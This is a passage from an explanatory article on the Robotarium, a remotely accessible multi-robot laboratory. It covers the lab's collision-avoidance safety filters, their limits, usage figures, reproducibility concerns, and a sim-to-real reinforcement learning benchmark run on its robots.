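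Emam and colleagues compared the robust filter with the ordinary one on the Robotarium, using 22 robots that started on a circle and repeatedly drove to the opposite side, so all their paths crossed in the middle. At least one pair of robots was too close for a total of 138 seconds with the ordinary filter, and no pair ever was with the robust one. The robust filter raised the average time to solve the program from 4.0 to 4.5 milliseconds. In 2021, Wilson and colleagues listed robust methods among the Robotarium's improvements, which shows that the laboratory had adopted the approach.

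The robust filter needs more space, however. If each robot in the head-on example might move 2 cm per second faster than commanded, the pair (with γ = 1) would have to stop about 13 cm apart instead of 8 cm, and at 10 cm they would have to back away.

Controllers designed for points usually steer a wheeled robot by controlling a point in front of its wheels. A filter that keeps these points apart doesn't necessarily keep the robots' bodies apart. Two robots reversing toward each other could touch while their points are still well separated. Emam and colleagues used robots with wheels near the back, so they placed the point at the center of the body, 3 cm ahead of the axle.

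The central filter calculates distances from the tracked positions, so a wrong position can make a dangerous command look safe. To guard against tracking or network failures, Kim and colleagues gave the GTernal a second filter that runs on the robot itself. It uses the robot's seven distance sensors, each covering 25 degrees and measuring up to 1.2 meters. For every obstacle a sensor detects, the robot applies the same type of barrier condition and solves its own small quadratic program.

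In one test, four robots crossed the arena past three obstacles that the tracking system could not detect. In another, three robots on a circle swapped places. In both tests, all the robots reached their goals without colliding. However, the tracking system still steered them toward those goals, so neither test reproduced a tracking failure. The sensors cover at most 175 of the 360 degrees around a robot, so a robot that reverses may hit something outside their view. The onboard filter treats obstacles as stationary, though Kim and colleagues argue that it also works between moving robots if they all use it with a suitable constant. The onboard filter is best understood as a backup for the central filter.

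In the single-integrator model, a safe command always exists as long as all the robots are a safe distance apart, because they can always stop, and stopping satisfies every inequality. The robust filter doesn't guarantee this, because it sometimes requires robots to back away, and a robot in a crowd or against a wall may have nowhere to go. Real robots also need time to brake, which the single-integrator model ignores.

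In *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2016), Wang and colleagues in Egerstedt's group acknowledged that the constraints could conflict in a crowd and leave the program without a solution. They proposed that a robot brake as hard as it can whenever its program has no solution. To make this safe, they tightened the constraints so that the robots always keep enough distance to stop completely. In a simulation with two robots, the filter modified the commands for 5.4 seconds with the tighter constraints, compared with 4.5 seconds with the ordinary ones.

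*Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2026) proves that checking robots in pairs can fail when they have limited acceleration. When two robots approach a resting robot from opposite sides, each pair looks safe on its own because the calculation assumes that the middle robot will accelerate away. But it can't accelerate in both directions at once, and a collision may already be unavoidable. Assuming weaker acceleration for every robot only raises the number of robots needed for a failure. If the constraints rely on a fraction θ of the real acceleration, they can fail for any chain of more than 1 + 1/θ robots, so failure becomes possible at four robots when θ is one half and at twelve when θ is one tenth. Wang and colleagues' braking rule avoids this failure because the middle robot only has to stop. Rostomyan and colleagues found that limited braking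 causes some violation of the barrier condition that no penalty in the program can eliminate, and they compensate with a larger safety margin.

The GTernals are slow enough that the single-integrator model is a reasonable approximation, and these conflicts are more serious for fast or heavy vehicles.

### Attacks on the computers

The filter checks only the velocities that a script sends to the robots, so a script could keep the robots safely apart while trying to steal data or take over the laboratory's server. Egerstedt said in 2020 that the Robotarium had faced multiple cyberattacks, and that Georgia Tech's information technology office was in "a constant state of nervousness" about it.

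The National Science Foundation project behind the safety research treated this as a separate problem. According to *Secure Open Access Multi Robot Systems*, a summary of the project, one of its ideas was the HoneyBot, a decoy robot meant to attract attackers.

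## What the results are worth for research and teaching

The Robotarium had few users in its first six months. The first person to use it after it opened was Jorge Cortés of the University of California, San Diego, one of the friends Egerstedt had begged for code. Submissions rose sharply after The Wall Street Journal put the laboratory on its front page.

| Period | Use | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 2017 | Over 100 people had submitted experiments | Robohub |
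| After the opening in August 2017 | Over 210 users | Project poster |
| Mid-2020 | About 1,200 registered users | Egerstedt |
| One year, reported in 2021 | 3,402 submissions, or about 9 a day | Wilson and colleagues |
| Three-day trial of the GTernals | 211 users' experiments, or about 70 a day | Kim and colleagues |

By mid-2020, only about 700 registered users, or 60%, had run an experiment. Some of the others wanted only the simulator, and in some teams ten people signed up but only one submitted code. Submissions come in bursts, and a single large class could account for three days of them, so it is unclear whether the jump from 9 experiments a day to 70 reflects real growth.

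When Georgia Tech sent its staff home in March 2020 because of the pandemic, it classed the Robotarium as a critical activity and kept it open. Egerstedt said that usage grew steadily from then on. By mid-2020, outside groups had published more than 100 peer-reviewed papers with experiments from the Robotarium.

Those papers are the best evidence that researchers find the laboratory useful, but their number doesn't show how much the robots contributed to each one. Egerstedt joked that speakers in his field tend to prove some theorems and then show the robots moving at the end. Such an experiment shows that a method can run on real robots, but rarely that it is better than another method or would work elsewhere.

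The team's main papers are all titled *The Robotarium*, with different subtitles. Pickem and colleagues described the prototype and its safety filter in a paper that won the award for best multi-robot systems paper at the 2017 ICRA conference. Wilson and colleagues' 2020 article in *IEEE Control Systems* discussed the lessons of remote access and introduced the GRITSBot X. Their 2021 paper covered automation and reported the failure rate. *A Remotely-Accessible, Multi-Robot Testbed for Control Research and Education* (2023) reviewed usage since 2017 and added a tutorial, so it is the most practical starting point for a new user.

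### Three kinds of reproducibility

Researchers may call a result reproducible if someone can rerun the same code on the same robots, if another laboratory can get the same result with different hardware, or if they can compare several methods on the same task. The Robotarium helps with all three, but to different degrees.

The Robotarium is best at rerunning code. An author can publish a script, and any reader can submit it to the same laboratory for free. In most of robotics, the original robots are in a private laboratory that readers can't use.

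One rerun proves little because physical runs vary. In *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab*, Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a German testbed of miniature cars whose computers run in a fixed, synchronized order. They call the testbed reproducible in that sense, but say that sensor noise and imperfect motors still make each run different. They therefore tested three control programs from three starting arrangements, three times each, for 27 runs. The repeats show how much results vary by chance, and the different arrangements show how much they depend on where the cars start. Robotarium users can do the same, since a script can specify starting positions.

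A more serious limit is that the robots change. A reader who reruns a script from 2017 will be using GTernals, which are almost four times as wide as the original GRITSBots. A formation that had plenty of room may no longer fit, and the safety filter has changed too. A result is easiest to check while the robots that produced it are still in service.

Repeating a result on other hardware takes more work. Kim and colleagues have published the GTernal's design files, and ten robots would cost about $3,700, not counting the tracking system. They note that older open designs have become hard to copy because some parts are no longer sold, and the GTernal could eventually have the same problem.

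A second laboratory open to outside users would help more. In 2020 Egerstedt mentioned a remote testbed at ETH Zurich, another in Paraguay that had gone offline, a "Robotarium-West" and discussions at the Kennedy Space Center. He hoped such laboratories would work together. Researchers at the Tokyo Institute of Technology had already coordinated their robots with those in Atlanta, 11,000 km away, despite a round-trip delay of 400 milliseconds. That experiment didn't test whether a result from one laboratory also held in the other.

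Researchers comparing methods on the Robotarium all use the same robots, arena and tracking system, which they couldn't do in separate laboratories. But users choose their own tasks, so results from two papers are seldom directly comparable, and researchers have had to build shared tasks on top of the testbed.

### How much of a result comes from the filter

The filter also complicates all three kinds of reproducibility. It may change the robots' commands, so a result depends on both the algorithm and the filter.

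According to Emam and colleagues, the filter keeps its changes small to preserve the user's objective. However, it minimizes them at each time step, not over the whole experiment. A robot that swerves slightly at the start may be near different robots a few seconds later, and its script will then produce different commands.

*Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026) reports an experiment at another laboratory in which robots learned group behaviors from examples and a protective layer kept the real robots from colliding. The simulator left out this layer, which affected the robots' behavior more than any other difference between simulation and hardware. When the real robots had to gather, they stopped farther apart than in simulation, but they did better than in simulation on a task that required them to control their speed. The Robotarium's simulators include its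 protective layer, so users can see much of the effect in advance.

Three of the Robotarium's first outside experiments, all on the tabletop prototype, relied on the filter to different degrees:

- **University of Texas at Dallas.** Six robots formed a regular hexagon using only their neighbors' relative positions, without exchanging messages. The theory treated robots as points and ignored collisions. According to Pickem and colleagues, the experiment depended on the supplied filter.
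- **University of Illinois.** Five robots met at one place while a sixth tried to prevent them. This method also treated robots as points and needed the filter.
- **Tokyo Institute of Technology.** A team of robots turned to face the same way, each using information only from its assigned neighbors. Pickem and colleagues say the experiment relied on the Robotarium's neighbor lists and its conversion to wheeled motion, and don't mention collision avoidance.

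The Illinois experiment needs the most careful reading. If the filter also covered the hostile robot, as it would in the standard setup, that robot could mislead the others but couldn't ram them. In that case, the experiment tested resistance to misleading behavior but not to ramming.

The team's documents conflict on these experiments. The project poster lists collision avoidance for Tokyo and not for Illinois, and it credits the Texas experiment to the Austin campus. Pickem and colleagues are more credible because they explain why the point-based methods needed the filter and thank three researchers from Dallas by name. But if the people who ran the laboratory could mix up which experiments used the filter, a reader is unlikely to work it out from a video.

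### What an author should report

Authors should give the date of the runs, the robot generation, the simulator version and the starting positions. They should also state how many runs they made, including failures, and whether the filter was on. If it was, readers need its settings, especially the minimum distance D and the constant γ.

It would also help to report how much the filter changed. One simple measure is

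A = Σ ‖u − û‖ / Σ ‖û‖

As before, û is the requested velocity and u the filtered one. The sums cover all robots and time steps. If A is 0, the filter never intervened. In the earlier head-on example, with the robots 20 cm apart and γ = 1, the requested speed was 0.1 m/s and the filtered speed was 0.042 m/s, so A for that moment is 0.58. An author can also run the simulation without the filter to see what the algorithm does on its own.

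The Robotarium's recorded data also need checking, because a tracking error can corrupt the positions that both the script and the final analysis use. *PUPPET* (2026), which proposes a remote laboratory that people enter through virtual reality and names the Robotarium as a representative shared laboratory, checks whether the record of each trial is complete and consistent. It also argues that a robot's path is often only part of what matters in an experiment, though this is less of a concern in the Robotarium's mostly empty arena.

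### A shared set of tasks for robots that learn

The largest published comparison of methods on the Robotarium comes from machine learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually learns a policy, a rule for choosing the next action. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several robots learn to act together. Training takes a huge number of attempts, so researchers train policies in simulation and then move them to real robots.

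In 2023 a group that included Harish Ravichandar of Georgia Tech released MARBLER, software that connects the Robotarium to standard learning programs. It included four shared tasks but ran slowly, because it couldn't use graphics processors or run many simulations at once. In *JaxRobotarium* (2025), Jain, Liu and colleagues rewrote the simulator in Jax, a programming library that can do both. Ravichandar also worked on this version, so it comes from the Robotarium's own university.

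With four robots, the new simulator ran about 150 times faster than the original, taking 9 milliseconds instead of 1.4 seconds for 10,000 time steps. Training was up to 20 times faster than with MARBLER. The new simulator reproduced the original's robot paths exactly, so it also has any errors the original had in modeling real robots.

Jain and colleagues kept MARBLER's four tasks and added four more:

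| Task | What the robots do |
|---|---|
| Arctic Transport | Two scouts guide two other robots across ice and water |
| Discovery | Some robots find landmarks and others tag them |
| Material Transport | Robots with different speeds and capacities empty two depots |
| Warehouse | Robots make deliveries between assigned zones |
| Navigation | Each robot reaches its own goal |
| Foraging | Robots with different abilities collect resources together |
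| Continuous-RWARE | Robots deliver requested shelves |
| Predator-Prey | Robots chase and tag a more agile robot |

The researchers trained four algorithms on every task. PQN and QMIX learn to estimate how much future reward each action will bring, while MAPPO and IPPO adjust the policy directly. For each combination of task and algorithm, they trained five policies and ran the best one on the Robotarium five times, for a total of 160 runs. No algorithm was best across all the tasks.

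On most tasks, the real robots did about as well as the simulated ones, somewhat better on some and somewhat worse on others. The table compares Discovery, one of these tasks, with the two on which Jain and colleagues found surprisingly large differences. The ± values are standard errors.

| Task and measure | Setting | PQN | QMIX | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery, landmarks tagged | Simulated | 5.0 ± 0.4 | 4.8 ± 0.2 | 4.6 ± 0.5 | 5.6 ± 0.2 |
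| | Real | 4.6 ± 0.2 | 5.0 ± 0.3 | 4.6 ± 0.5 | 5.6 ± 0.2 |
| Predator-Prey, tags | Simulated | 4.4 ± 1.7 | 0.4 ± 0.2 | 1.4 ± 0.9 | 5.2 ± 1.7 |
| | Real | 1.4 ± 0.5 | 3.6 ± 1.7 | 0.6 ± 0.4 | 3.8 ± 1.2 |
| Continuous-RWARE, shelves delivered | Simulated | 1.0 ± 0.7 | 0.8 ± 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| | Real | 0.8 ± 0.3 | 6.2 ± 2.7 | 0 | 0 |

In Predator-Prey, QMIX ranked last in simulation but second on the real robots. A researcher choosing a method by simulation alone would have rejected it. Jain and colleagues explain that a small change in the robots' positions can make the prey flee another way, after which the two runs have little in common. In Discovery, the landmarks stay still, so small errors remain small. Jain and colleagues conclude that a simulator can be accurate for one robot and still be wrong about how several robots interact. The Robotarium's older 5 mm measurement came from a single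 robot following waypoints, so it could not have revealed this.

The exact differences are uncertain because each combination had only five real runs. The Continuous-RWARE result is especially doubtful. In a larger simulated test, with 100 runs of each policy, QMIX delivered an average of 3.6 shelves, so the table's simulated figure of 0.8 is probably unusually low and exaggerates the improvement on real robots. In Foraging, the results for PQN and QMIX are identical to the last digit, both in simulation and on the robots, which may be a copying error.

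No collisions were recorded in any simulated or real run. That is good evidence that the filter works, but the collision count therefore can't be used to tell which algorithm learned to drive more safely.

Jain and colleagues then tried to reduce the difference in Predator-Prey by adding random noise to the robots' actions during training, so that the policies would learn to cope with imperfect movement. They tested PQN and QMIX from three starting arrangements, with five trials each.

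| Training | PQN tags, simulated | PQN tags, real | QMIX tags, simulated | QMIX tags, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| With noise | 6.7 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

For PQN, the noise nearly tripled the number of tags on real robots. The loss between simulation and reality fell from 47% to 30%, although it grew in absolute terms, from 1.4 tags to 2.0. For QMIX, the difference almost disappeared, but the real robots made fewer tags. The QMIX figures vary too much between runs to show whether that decline was real. A smaller difference between simulation and reality makes results easier to predict, but doesn't necessarily make the robots better at the task.

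These extra trials bring the total to more than 200 runs on the Robotarium. Few research groups without their own laboratory could otherwise test learned policies that often.

Jain and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The simulator doesn't model cameras or laser scanners. The Robotarium's robots are identical, so the researchers had to create differences artificially, for example by limiting some robots' speed. In most tasks the robots could see nearly everything they needed, and all the policies used one type of neural network. The real laboratory can't run Jax, so a policy can train with one version of the filter in the simulator and run with another on the robots. The two versions use different solvers and sometimes produce different commands for the same situation.

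Their paper also calls the robots GRITSBots, although Kim and colleagues had described the much larger GTernal the year before. Anyone who wants to repeat the experiment would have to find out which robots it used.

### How other testbeds compare

Duckietown, a teaching and research platform with small self-driving cars, and the Cambridge RoboMaster, a research platform with fast-moving robots, are mainly designs for other laboratories to copy. Jain and colleagues' comparison lists neither as having a safety guarantee or hardware open to outside users. It is too strict about access to Duckietown, since the remote testbed Egerstedt mentioned at ETH Zurich was a Duckietown laboratory. Copying a platform costs more than uploading a script, but makes it easier for several laboratories to check the same result.

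The Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab, where Beerwerth and colleagues worked, has 20 cars at 1:18 scale. The researchers ran only three at a time, because early trials with up to five led to frequent collisions and people had to keep stepping in. After each crash, somebody put the cars back by hand. Resetting cars by hand would be impossible in a laboratory that runs strangers' code overnight, but it let the researchers measure how often their policies caused collisions. The Robotarium's filter hides that information. A method meant for vehicles without such a filter needs testing somewhere that allows collisions, or at least in simulation with the filter off.

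### Classes, schools and hackathons

Egerstedt's team designed the Robotarium for research and didn't expect it to become popular in teaching, but class projects became one of its most common uses. Public high schools and Girl Scout troops also ran experiments, and in his 2020 talk Egerstedt mentioned a robotics hackathon in Nepal planned for the following week.

Egerstedt contrasted the Robotarium with an ordinary teaching laboratory, where students might adjust only three settings of a controller. Research requires the freedom to try bad ideas, and students benefit from it too, since they can submit a flawed program without breaking a robot. However, a program that would have caused a crash may look fine in the video because the filter corrected it.

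Nobody seems to have measured how much students learn from the Robotarium. The French graduate course by Bertrand and colleagues shows how a teacher can move a class from equations to real robots, but not whether using the robots improved the students' understanding. The *Control Research and Education* paper reasonably argues that it should, because simple simulations often leave out wheel slip, communication delays and sensor noise. To test this, a teacher could give two groups the same simulated exercises, let only one group run its code on the robots, and then ask both to predict how a new program would behave on real hardware.
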